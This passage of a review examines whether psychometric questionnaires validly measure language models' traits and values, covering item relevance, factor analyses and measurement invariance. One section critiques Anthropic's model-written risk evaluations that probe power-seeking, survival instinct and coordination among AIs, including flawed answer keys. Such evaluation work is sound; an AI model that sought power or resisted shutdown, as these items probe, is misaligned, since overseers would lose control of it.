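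Refusals are also more common for some personas than for others. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) gave an abortion stigma scale to models playing 627 personas. One model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused the whole scale in at least one of three runs for 107 personas. It did so more often for personas who were aged 15 to 18, very religious or without a high-school education, so an average over the remaining answers would underrepresent those groups.

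A model may also refuse an item for reasons unrelated to its content. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer a questionnaire about beliefs, such as whether the world is safe, when asked to answer as an accountant who helps clients evade taxes. It declined in all 173 recorded attempts but answered every item under three other identities. The study reports the missing tax-evader condition and leaves Sonnet out of that comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined all 42 items of a worldview survey while a 60-turn dialogue was still in its context. Refusals bear on content validity only when they recur for a particular item across personas and contexts.

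### The items that models wrote

Anthropic's 2022 collection of propensity items comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and colleagues. Researchers still use two parts of it heavily. The persona sets cover more than 100 traits and views, with 1,000 yes/no statements for each. The Advanced AI Risk sets contain about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as power-seeking, wish for survival and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Crowd workers wrote roughly a third of the risk questions, and a language model wrote the rest.

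*Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a critique from a 2024 research program, describes how the model-written risk questions were produced. Each prompt explained a worry, for example that an AI system might seek more power than its tasks require, and asked for a question to test for it, with examples written by Anthropic's researchers. An early version of Claude wrote one question per request. In a separate request, a model decided which answer showed the behavior, and crowd workers spot-checked the results. The procedure does start from a definition of the construct, which many questionnaires lack. But a model supplied both the questions and the answer key, so the sets partly record what a 2022 model associated with power-seeking. One question asks whether the respondent will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human double-checking. The answer key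 scores "of course" as power-seeking, though that answer could equally be a forecast about technology.

The answer key is balanced in some sets and not in others. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, calculated what a model would score by always choosing the first option. It would score 50% on the three persona sets on risk attitudes, where "yes" and "no" match the key equally often, but 38% on power-seeking and 62% on survival instinct. A model that answered this way without regard to the questions would therefore appear to value survival much more than power.

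Dhoot and colleagues also found that some questions in these two sets have up to seven or eight options, contrary to the documentation. According to the critique, only the human-written questions have more than two options, so Dhoot and colleagues were probably running the human-written sets under the name "model-written evaluations". Other researchers may well have done the same. Under COSMIN the two versions are separate instruments, and their results differ. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer in 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all 16 categories, the average gap between the two versions was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

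Inverted answer keys may explain part of that gap. The critique also reports that the keys for the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories were entirely inverted. If that applies to the model-written power-seeking questions, and nobody corrected it before the comparison, Haiku's 88% was really 12%, and the gap would be 13 points in the other direction. Topics also seem to explain some of the differences. The critics reduced the gap to two or three points by generating new questions with a stronger model, but only after telling it to write about the topics of the human-written questions. Two sets of questions that sample different parts of a construct can give different scores even if neither contains a bad item.

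The critics also found plainer faults. In rare cases, answer options ended in hints such as "(PICK THIS)" and "(DON'T PICK THIS)". Some records had options but no question, and some identical questions appeared more than ten times. Yet when the critics had GPT-4o-mini grade all the risk questions from 1 to 10 for relevance, correct labels and freedom from confounding, the model-written questions averaged 8.1, the human-written ones 7.2, and the example questions by Anthropic's own researchers 7.5. A language model's grades on these criteria are of doubtful reliability, but they give no reason to trust a question more because a person wrote it.

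Researchers have since also used the sets to compute steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its output toward some behavior. They compute a vector by comparing activations on answers that match the behavior with activations on answers that do not. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) drew most of its 40 datasets from the collection, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) used 36. Braun found that steering works less reliably when the activation differences within a set point in different directions. One plausible cause of this variation is that the set's items measure several constructs.

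Some later descriptions of the sets also do not match the items. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the risk-seeking set as a test of whether the model favors riskier actions, but the items ask whether the model would make certain statements. The first statement in the risk-averse set is about preferring bonds and bank deposits to stocks, but a model has no savings to invest. Dhoot and colleagues, who use eight of the sets to look for side effects of training, are more careful. They treat only the difference between the original and the trained model's scores as a measurement. Taking the difference removes any fault that affects both scores equally, but it does not fix irrelevant items.

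### Items taken from real use

Other researchers have tried to start from what people actually ask models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) recommends tests that are close to real tasks and have enough theory behind them to cover the main dimensions of the construct. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) went furthest toward this in *Value Portrait*. They collected 104 queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five responses to each. About 46 people then rated each of the 520 responses for how similar it was to their own thoughts. The raters, 681 in all, also filled in short versions of Schwartz's values questionnaire and a Big Five inventory. If people with high benevolence scores tended to identify with a response, it became a benevolence item. A model that takes the test also rates how similar each response is to its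 own thoughts.

This method checks what each item is about rather than accepting anyone's claim about it, and the results suggest that this caution is justified. When the researchers applied it to samples from two older datasets, only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other kept their original value labels. They had also asked GPT-4o for responses that expressed a particular value, and only 11% of the responses did so by this standard.

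The standard is noisy, however. To pass, a response needed a correlation above 0.3 in either direction, with p below 0.05. With 46 raters, a correlation that large occurs by chance about 4% of the time. Pairing 520 responses with 15 values and traits gives 7,800 correlations, so about 330 would pass even if no response had a real connection with any value or trait. The study found 836, so a fair share of the labels could be due to chance. COSMIN also treats a correlation with another questionnaire as evidence of construct validity, not content validity. The origin of the queries does support content validity, but only to a degree. The chatbot queries are all opening messages, and a filter removed harmful ones, so the test doesn't cover long tasks or the situations that worry safety researchers. It does spread its items more evenly over Schwartz's ten values than the older datasets do. Its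 most common value has 3.7 times as many items as its rarest, compared with 9.8 and 18.4 times in the older datasets.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used these items to check the established questionnaires. They gave eight open models a long and a short version of both Schwartz's values questionnaire and a Big Five inventory. They also calculated the probability each model assigned to the *Value Portrait* responses when given only the query. Each method yields a ranking of values or traits for every model. Rankings from the long and short questionnaires agreed well, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for traits. Rankings from the questionnaires and the response probabilities agreed much less, with average correlations of only 0.11 to 0.31. Telling a model to be elderly or left-wing shifted its answers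 on the 40-item values questionnaire much as those groups differ in a European survey, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity for response probabilities was −0.03.

Song and colleagues attribute the coherent questionnaire scores largely to wording that reveals what the items measure. An item about having "a forgiving nature", for example, is obviously about agreeableness. When asked to match items to constructs, models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 on the established questionnaires but scored only 0.09 on *Value Portrait* (F1, an accuracy score where 1 is perfect). The researchers then rewrote 84 established items to make the constructs less obvious. "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps conversations going after others have run out of things to say. After the rewrite, the share of score variation explained by the intended construct fell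 from 49% to 24% in the Big Five inventory and from 53% to 43% in the values questionnaire, though the second drop could be chance (p = 0.078).

This is good evidence that models respond to cues in the wording, at least for the Big Five. It is less clear that the established items have worse content. Under COSMIN, respondents should understand the items, and a patient filling in the PHQ-9 can see that it concerns depression. If seven models cannot identify an item's link with benevolence, an expert panel may also judge the item irrelevant. In a separate check, people's ratings of the *Value Portrait* responses did follow their own questionnaire profiles, so the labels mean something for humans. Nobody has shown that they mean the same for models, and the low agreement could come from either method.

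### Memorized inventories

Popular inventories are widely available online, so models have probably seen them in training. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four inventories, including a 44-item Big Five inventory and the 40-item values questionnaire. They conclude that contamination is widespread, but their tests measure rather different things.

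Two tests measured how well models recall inventory items. In the first, models were given an inventory's name and an item number, and the text they produced had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real item. A short definition of the trait, used as a baseline, scored 0.32, so on average the models did no better than text that only describes what the inventory measures. GPT-5 reached 0.56. In the second, the researchers masked the most informative word of each item. Models restored it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79%. Some of these words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, and the researchers had no comparison model known not to have seen the items in training.

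The other tests mostly require comprehension. Models matched items to their dimensions almost perfectly, with an average F1 of 0.94, but a reader who had never seen the inventory could match "worries a lot" to neuroticism. Models also chose answers that would produce a requested score, which a person could do after looking at the scale. Their average error was 0.45 points, compared with at least 1.73 for random choice, and the best models came within about 0.1.

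Memorization mostly does not threaten content validity. An item is no less relevant because the respondent has seen it before, and a model that has learned the scoring key has, if anything, interpreted the item as intended. The risk is a response set, in which the model uses the key to give the answers that look best. New items would help against recall, but not against this response set if models can infer an unfamiliar item's purpose from its wording.

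### Two instruments under the three tests

COSMIN's criteria can be applied to the 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, treated as a measure of a model's default values. Its subscales differ in relevance. The three hedonism items are all about enjoying oneself, so they fail unless the construct is something like how favorably the model speaks of pleasure when giving advice. Of the four benevolence items, those about helping and forgiving people make sense for a chatbot, but loyalty to friends is doubtful, and one irrelevant item is enough to put the subscale below the 85% threshold. A study that doesn't define "benevolence" for a model is rated "indeterminate" instead, as Chambers and colleagues advise for unclear constructs.

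The questionnaire covers all the human values in Schwartz's theory but omits others that matter in a model, such as accepting correction and admitting uncertainty, so its completeness is insufficient for most safety purposes. Comprehension is probably sufficient, because models recognized the intended value fairly well in the experiment by Song and colleagues, though recognizing an item's topic is weaker evidence of comprehension than a cognitive interview would provide.

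The model-written power-seeking questions do better on relevance in one respect, because they come with a definition of power-seeking and ask about AI systems. It is unknown whether 85% of them fit that definition. A language model's average grade can't establish this, but a panel of seven people could do so in an afternoon by reading a random sample. Completeness looks insufficient, because scores seem to depend so much on which topics the writer chose. Most of the questions are probably clear enough, apart from those with hints or missing text. An inverted key would make the scores wrong however good the questions are, so anyone who uses the set should check the key first.

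All of these ratings are based on reading the items and on studies with other aims, so the evidence is of very low certainty under COSMIN. For health questionnaires, Chambers and colleagues suggest using evidence of poor content to improve the instrument. This is easy to do for language model questionnaires, because developers can delete duplicates, correct keys and add missing topics without recruiting new patients. The revised questionnaire would need a new version number and new ratings.

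## Factor analyses: structural validity and internal consistency

A questionnaire with relevant items can still produce a meaningless total score if the items do not reflect the same underlying variable. Researchers have used factor analysis to check this for language models, mostly on Big Five inventories and Schwartz's values questionnaire. Their conclusions conflict, partly because they rely on different statistics.

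### How a factor analysis works

A factor analysis starts from a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. Software computes the correlation between every pair of items. Suppose that three extraversion items correlate at 0.56 (first and second), 0.48 (first and third) and 0.42 (second and third). If a single factor accounts for these correlations, each one equals the product of the two items' loadings:

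$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce the three items' correlations exactly. Three loadings can match almost any three positive correlations, so this fit is not yet evidence for the factor. A fourth item makes the model testable because it adds three correlations but only one loading. If it correlates at 0.40 with the first item and 0.35 with the second, its loading must be 0.5, and its correlation with the third item should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. An observed correlation of 0.05 would suggest that something besides the single factor affects the answers. The model's degrees of freedom equal the number of correlations minus the number of loadings, which is zero for three items and two for four.

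In a confirmatory analysis, the software finds the loadings that bring the predicted grouping closest to the observed correlations, and the fit indices summarize the remaining misfit. Two of them build on chi-square ($\chi^2$), a statistic that grows with the misfit and with the number of respondents *n*:

$$\text{CFI} = 1-\frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_0 - df_0} \qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{df_M\,(n-1)}}$$

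Here *M* is the predicted model, 0 is a model in which no items correlate, and *df* is the degrees of freedom. A CFI of 0.50 therefore means that the predicted factors remove only half of model 0's misfit. COSMIN's threshold is 0.95.

In an exploratory analysis, the software extracts one factor after another, each accounting for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and the researcher decides how many to keep. A common rule is to keep factors that account for more variation than a single item does. The software then rotates the factors, redistributing the loadings so that each item loads mainly on one factor. Rotation does not change the overall fit. A Big Five inventory should produce five blocks of items, one for each trait.

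Both kinds of analysis need many respondents. COSMIN's checklist gives its top rating for sample size to studies with at least seven respondents per item and at least 100 in total, and rates fewer than five per item as inadequate. A study of a 60-item inventory therefore needs at least 420 respondents to get the top rating.

### What a high alpha leaves open

When all items have the same variance, the formula for Cronbach's alpha simplifies to

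$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

where *k* is the number of items and $\bar{r}$ their average correlation. The formula uses only the average, so it ignores which items correlate with which. Take a scale with five items about sociability and five about tidiness. Items within each group correlate at 0.6, and items from different groups do not correlate at all. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 are within a group, so the average correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.78. The scale clears COSMIN's pass mark of 0.70 while measuring two unrelated things, and a messy extravert gets the same score as a tidy recluse. This is why COSMIN rates alpha as indeterminate without evidence of a single dimension. A directional response bias can also distort alpha, in a direction that depends on the mix of forward- and reverse-keyed items.

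### Fifty biographies and a Big Five inventory

The best-known favorable results come from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models a 300-item Big Five inventory, with 60 items per trait, and a second inventory of 44 items. To create varied respondents, they combined 50 short biographies, such as one of an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli, with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. This produced 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 answer sheets per model. Each item went into a separate prompt, so no answer could influence another.

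Alpha on the long inventory was at least 0.75 for every trait in 11 of the 12 models trained to follow instructions. In GPT-4o it ranged from 0.95 to 0.97. None of the six base models, which lack that training, reached 0.70 on any trait. One of them, PaLM 62B, had an alpha of −0.55 for conscientiousness but a McDonald's omega of 1.00. Omega is an alternative to alpha that uses factor loadings. The negative alpha means that the average covariance between items was slightly negative after reverse-scoring. This could happen if PaLM gave similar answers to opposite statements. The researchers required alpha, omega and a third statistic all to reach 0.70, which guards against such cases.

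For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at 0.90 on average. Scores for different traits correlated at 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the Big Five are only weakly related in people. So the two inventories give a persona similar scores, but they distinguish the traits less well than they do in people.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* presents the method as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for popular chatbots. That validation did not depend on structural validity. Serapio-García and colleagues considered conventional factor analysis inappropriate because their personas recur in fixed combinations and do not vary as randomly sampled individuals would. They also considered it unnecessary because they scored each trait as a simple average of its items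 and had other evidence of validity. Under COSMIN, using an average is a reason to test structural validity, because an average is only interpretable if the items belong together.

A supplementary exploratory factor analysis covered the 13 models whose data were suitable. Just over 72% of items loaded at least 0.30 on the expected factor in the two best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with under 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. COSMIN requires all items to meet that threshold. The factors also matched the ordinary trait scores unevenly. GPT-4o's extraversion score correlated at only 0.41 with the factor labeled extraversion, so the two shared about 17% of their variance.

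Even if every answer sheet counts as a respondent, 1,250 sheets for 300 items is 4.2 per item, below COSMIN's minimum of five. The effective sample is smaller still because the sheets come from only 50 biographies, each repeated 25 times with different wording.

The persona method creates some of the structure that researchers then find in the factor analysis. If a persona mentions an animal shelter and the model infers that the person is kind, its answers to dozens of agreeableness items will rise together. The structure also depends on how researchers write the personas. Wang, Zou and Jiang (2025), in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, based theirs on structured interviews about personality and obtained more human-like variety in the answers. These findings are good evidence that a model can portray people coherently.

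### Schwartz's values in four chatbots

Schwartz's theory is the most widely used framework for studying models' values, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*. Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues ran an early test of its structure in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024). In August 2023 they gave the revised, 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each. They told each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each item matched that style. The scores therefore reflect what a chatbot's output implies about its developers' intentions, which may differ from the values it shows in use.

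Alpha ranged from 0.74 for tradition to 0.97 for stimulation. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues then ran a separate confirmatory analysis for each of the ten basic values. Achievement, hedonism and stimulation have only three items each, so their models had no degrees of freedom and their fit could not be tested. The model for benevolence did not converge, meaning the software found no stable solution. Of the remaining six values, conformity, security, tradition and self-direction had CFIs of about 0.97, while power had 0.92 and universalism 0.87. They nevertheless describe the fit as acceptable for nine of the ten values, counting the three with only three items.

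They did not use RMSEA because it depends on sample size. Their chi-squares imply an RMSEA between 0.14 and 0.26, above COSMIN's threshold of 0.06. RMSEA tends to be too high in small samples, so these values are only weak evidence of misfit, and the small samples also make the high CFIs weak evidence of fit. A single-factor model with six items has nine degrees of freedom, but the models for conformity, power and tradition have eight. These models probably contain a second factor or an extra correlation between items, in which case a good fit would not show that the value has a single dimension.

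The biggest weakness is the sample, which consists of 40 answer sheets from four chatbots. The chatbots' profiles differed enough for a statistical classifier to separate them, so the effective number of respondents is closer to four than 40. If one chatbot rates every hedonism item low and another rates them all high, the items will correlate strongly across the 40 sheets, even if they have nothing else in common.

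The correlations between values give mixed support to Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle where neighbors should correlate positively and opposites negatively. Conformity and tradition, which are neighbors, correlated at 0.62. But conformity and benevolence, which are also close on the circle, correlated at −0.55. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues list this negative correlation among the results that resemble Schwartz's model, although it contradicts it.

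### The circle appears when the prompt names a value

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, tested the circle directly. They gave the same questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, with five kinds of prompt and 300 runs for each. A basic prompt only asked how similar the model was to the person described. The other four told the model to answer under a given name, as someone with a given age, gender, job and hobby, as a character it had written itself, or as a person who holds a given value. They took the text for this last kind, which they call a value anchor, from a different questionnaire, so the wording did not repeat the items.

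They used multidimensional scaling, which plots the 19 values of the revised theory as points on a plane and puts strongly correlated values close together. They rotated and shifted each model's map to align it with one from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, then added up the squared distances between corresponding points, so a perfect match scores zero.

| Prompt | Mismatch with the human map, across models and temperatures |
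|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42–0.92 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Name | 0.12–0.71 |
| Self-written character | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

With the basic prompt, either a model's runs hardly differed from one another or the model answered items about the same value inconsistently. The anchor produced the circle in every model. On average, an anchor raised the score of the value it named, raised neighboring values a little less, and lowered those on the opposite side of the circle, in a pattern close to a sine wave.

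The prompt gave no instructions about those other values, so the models generalized from one value to the rest, roughly as those values correlate in people. But the researchers had placed a respondent at each point of the circle before they measured it. The result supports using anchored models to simulate a population, but not scoring a model's default values on 19 scales, because the prompt closest to that use gave the worst match for most of the models.

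*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) provides some related evidence from a model's internal activations. It identified a direction in the activations for each of Schwartz's ten basic values and compared these directions. Values that Schwartz groups together had similar directions, as his theory suggests, but so did some opposing values, such as security and self-direction. The directions may capture which values a text discusses rather than which it favors, so security and self-direction could have similar directions simply because people discuss them together.

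### Studies that did not recover the human factors

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) also used personas but came to a much less favorable conclusion in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They gave a 60-item Big Five inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, with 100 personas each, and presented the items either in separate conversations or all in one. Average alphas ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, so all of them met COSMIN's minimum. The five-factor model fit badly in every case, with CFIs between 0.24 and 0.58 and RMSEAs between 0.10 and 0.39. When the items shared a conversation, Llama 2 had the highest alpha, 0.94, but a CFI of 0.32.

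Testing each trait separately improved the fit somewhat, raising GPT-4's average CFI to 0.78, about the same as for people on this simple model. The inventory's designers get a good fit for people by dividing each trait into three facets and adding a factor for the tendency to agree with everything. When Sühr and colleagues tried this on the language models' answers, the software found no solution for any of the language models. They concluded that alpha cannot be interpreted here as a measure of reliability, which is also what COSMIN's rule implies.

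Without personas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1, which left almost no variation to analyze. The researchers then created variation by fixing the answer to the first item and letting the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation. The five factors did not appear in these responses either.

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) treated each run of a model as a respondent. They compared 401 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, with the temperature varying between 0 and 1, with 365 British adults. They used the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality dimensions with ten items each, and a 42-item questionnaire about dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

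GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which ruled out factor analysis. For the dark traits, the other two models' items shared too little variation to justify factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory analysis for GPT-3.5 Turbo produced impossible correlations between factors (above 1), and the one for GPT-4 did not converge. Exploratory analyses gave mostly arbitrary groupings. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait they belonged to. Peereboom and colleagues repeated the analysis with 401 new runs at each of ten fixed temperatures and still found no sensible structure. The human answers grouped largely as expected, although their CFI was only 0.75.

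The study also shows that average scores can mislead. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which might alarm a safety team, but its cruelty score correlated at 0.40 with its score for honesty and humility, compared with −0.33 in people. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as theory predicts, so a researcher who looked only at total scores would have concluded that the questionnaires worked for it.

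Peereboom and colleagues suggest that models may not have these traits at all. Their data cannot show this, because a single model's runs may differ only by chance. They acknowledge this possibility but reply that honesty should then still correlate with the dark traits as theory predicts. This does not clearly follow, because those correlations also come from differences between runs.

Using many models as respondents avoids this problem. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first assessed the content of five Big Five inventories. The original items did not reach sufficient content validity for models, but adapted items could. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Two traits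 with a correlation of 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so reporting them separately adds very little. The researchers also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that alignment training shifts scores toward socially desirable traits. This could explain why the traits merged, because a model that shifted further would appear more agreeable, more conscientious and more open at once.

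This is the strongest evidence against Big Five profiles of default models. The sample was large, the items were suitable, and the respondents were the models that developers want to compare. However, models from the same family are not independent, so the effective sample size is between 49 and 244.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

If several traits merge within one inventory, different questionnaires may also be measuring the same thing. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues tested this in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), using 50 models and 45 questionnaires about personality, emotion, values, thinking styles and well-being. They sent each item in a separate request, with a neutral prompt and no persona. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting its items by their loadings on the questionnaire's first factor. Then they applied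 principal component analysis to these scores. This method is related to factor analysis but summarizes all the variation in the scores, not only the variation they share.

The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. With 45 unrelated scores and 50 models, one would expect the largest component to explain roughly 8% by chance. The first component correlated above 0.50, ignoring sign, with 32 of the 45 questionnaires. These included measures of empathy (0.95), mindfulness (0.94) and the need for clear answers (0.91).

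The researchers call this component the Pinocchio dimension because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have inner experiences. As evidence, they report that items about dizziness, trembling, grief and other bodily or emotional states tended to correlate positively with the component. Models also disagreed less about some items when told to answer as a typical human, and a score built from those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. Both scores come from the same neutral answers, so part of this correlation is expected.

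The third piece of evidence is the most independent. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including how much inner life an item attributes to the respondent and how socially desirable agreeing is. For the 289 items with usable data, both of these properties predicted an item's correlation with the component (standardized coefficients of 0.23 for inner life and −0.41 for social desirability). A high-scoring model thus tends to claim feelings and to endorse statements that make a poor impression. Together, the six properties explained 22% of the variation between items. Some of the strongest items fit neither pattern well. Models that agreed with items about friendship at work tended to score high, while those that agreed with items about loneliness tended to score low.

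Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that the component comes from post-training, in which developers may reward agreeable answers and discourage claims to be human. But models from the same company often have very different scores. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.5. If training is the cause, companies do not seem to be setting these scores on purpose.

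The analysis used one score per questionnaire, so it does not test the structure of any single questionnaire. A few of those scores also rest on little data. For example, only two models answered every item of one questionnaire about coping. The finding does undermine a common type of comparison. If one model scores higher than another on empathy and lower on emotional control, the two results may reflect the same difference.

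Other researchers look for dimensions that suit models better. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes five: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Some are close to Schwartz's values. Risk-taking, for example, correlated at −0.78 with security, −0.72 with conformity and 0.60 with self-direction, so it largely reproduces his contrast between openness to change and conservation. Rationality had no correlation as high as 0.5 with any of his values, so it may distinguish models in a way that a values questionnaire designed for humans misses.

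### Why the studies disagree

Differences in who the respondents were explain much of the disagreement. A capable model portrays the differences between people fairly well, so its personas can partly reproduce the human structure. But there is no particular reason to expect the differences that training creates between default models to follow human traits. Rozen and colleagues' results show the effect of changing the respondents within a single study. With the same questionnaire, GPT-4's mismatch with the human map at temperature zero fell from 0.92 to 0.23 when they replaced the basic prompt with value anchors.

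This cannot explain why Serapio-García and colleagues and Sühr and colleagues disagree, since both used personas. The choice of statistic matters more here. Both groups found high alphas. Sühr and colleagues then tested the five factors with a confirmatory analysis, which failed, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues relied mainly on correlations with other tests. Their exploratory analysis would also have failed COSMIN's criteria.

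The inventories' different lengths exaggerate the contrast. By the simplified formula, an alpha of 0.95 on a 60-item scale implies an average correlation between items of 0.24, which would give an alpha of 0.79 on a 12-item scale. GPT-4's alpha of 0.92 on the 12-item scales used by Sühr and colleagues implies an average correlation of about 0.49. So the items correlated more strongly in the study with the unfavorable conclusion.

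Sühr and colleagues had only 100 personas for 60 items, and such a small sample inflates chi-square and makes the fit look worse than it is. That would hardly turn a good fit into a CFI of 0.32, but a study with 500 varied personas might well find a higher CFI for GPT-4. Nearly all the confirmatory analyses used models from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models may portray people more coherently, although the two studies from 2026 give no sign that default models have come closer to the human structure.

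### Ratings under COSMIN

The table applies COSMIN's thresholds to each questionnaire as the researchers used it.

| Questionnaire and respondents | Structural validity | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 300-item Big Five inventory, personas (Serapio-García and colleagues) | Insufficient: at best about 72% of items load as expected | Indeterminate, despite alphas up to 0.98 |
| Schwartz's questionnaire, runs of four chatbots (Hadar-Shoval and colleagues) | Sufficient for four values, insufficient for two, indeterminate for four | Indeterminate |
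| Schwartz's questionnaire, value anchors (Rozen and colleagues) | Indeterminate: COSMIN has no threshold for multidimensional scaling | No alpha reported |
| 60-item Big Five inventory, personas (Sühr and colleagues) | Insufficient | Indeterminate |
| HEXACO-60, runs of one model (Peereboom and colleagues) | Insufficient | No alpha reported for models |
| Dark-trait scale, runs of one model (Peereboom and colleagues) | Indeterminate: no analysis was possible | No alpha reported for models |
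| Adapted Big Five inventory, 244 models (Zierahn and colleagues) | Insufficient: four traits merge | Indeterminate, whatever the alphas |

Only conformity, security, tradition and self-direction in the four chatbots receive "sufficient" ratings, and these depend on COSMIN's rule that one good fit index is enough. The evidence for them has very low certainty. A sample below 50 lowers certainty by two levels, and treating ten runs of a chatbot as ten respondents should lower it by at least one more. Because the evidence is so weak, the alphas for these four values also remain indeterminate.

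A proper test of a single subscale would be fairly easy. Six items require about 100 respondents, and Zierahn and colleagues have shown that researchers can collect answers from more than twice as many models. Testing all 57 items of Schwartz's questionnaire would require about 400 models, and it may be hard to find that many that aren't derived from the same few models.

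## Comparisons across languages, personas and humans: measurement invariance

Researchers often compare a model's scores with human averages, its answers in Arabic with its answers in English, or one persona with another. These comparisons assume that the questionnaire works the same way in both groups of responses. That assumption can be false even when the questionnaire has a high alpha and a well-fitting factor model in each group analyzed alone.

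### From equal factors to equal intercepts

The usual test starts from an equation for the answer to each item:

$$X_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the respondent's level of the construct, $\lambda_i$ is the item's loading, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected answer from a respondent whose level is zero. In a multi-group analysis, researchers fit the factor model to both groups at once, then constrain more of these quantities to be equal across the groups at each step. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) explains what each step permits.

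| Step | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Only the list of dimensions |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How widely the construct varies |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Residual, or strict | Also the amount of noise | Raw scale scores |

If the fit gets much worse at one step, the groups differ in the parameters that step set equal. Cipriani and colleagues use a common rule that accepts a step when the CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

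Suppose a benevolence scale has four items, each with an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5. Everyone in two groups has a benevolence level of 1, so the expected answer to every item is 3.5. If the item about loyalty to friends instead has an intercept of 4 in the second group, the expected answer to it there is 4.5. The second group then averages 3.75 on the scale and the first averages 3.5, even though the groups are equally benevolent.

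Adding a constant to an item does not change its correlations with other items, so each group's alpha and loadings stay the same, and only the joint analysis can detect the problem. But even the joint analysis could not detect it if all four intercepts were a point higher in the second group, because the data would look just like a real difference in benevolence. Reverse-keyed items help because a general habit of agreeing pushes their scores the other way.

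### People and language models

In 2023 Sühr and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five inventory online. They measured agreement bias as the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed items, after reverse-scoring the latter. A respondent who always chose 5 would have a bias of 5 − 1 = 4. The average bias was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's bias was within the human range, though higher than that of 89% of people.

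A bias of 1.5 would appear if the intercepts were 0.75 too high for forward-keyed items and 0.75 too low for reverse-keyed items. These errors cancel on a scale with equal numbers of both, but on a scale with only forward-keyed items, the model would score 0.75 points above a person with the same trait level.

The same study found the good alphas and poorly fitting factor models described in the previous section. The poor fit kept Sühr and colleagues from running a multi-group test, since forcing quantities to be equal across groups can only make the fit worse. They instead concluded from the pattern of loadings that the inventory is not invariant between people and models. That is reasonable, but their human benchmark was also weak, with a CFI of only 0.71 for the plain five-factor model in people who took the 50-item inventory.

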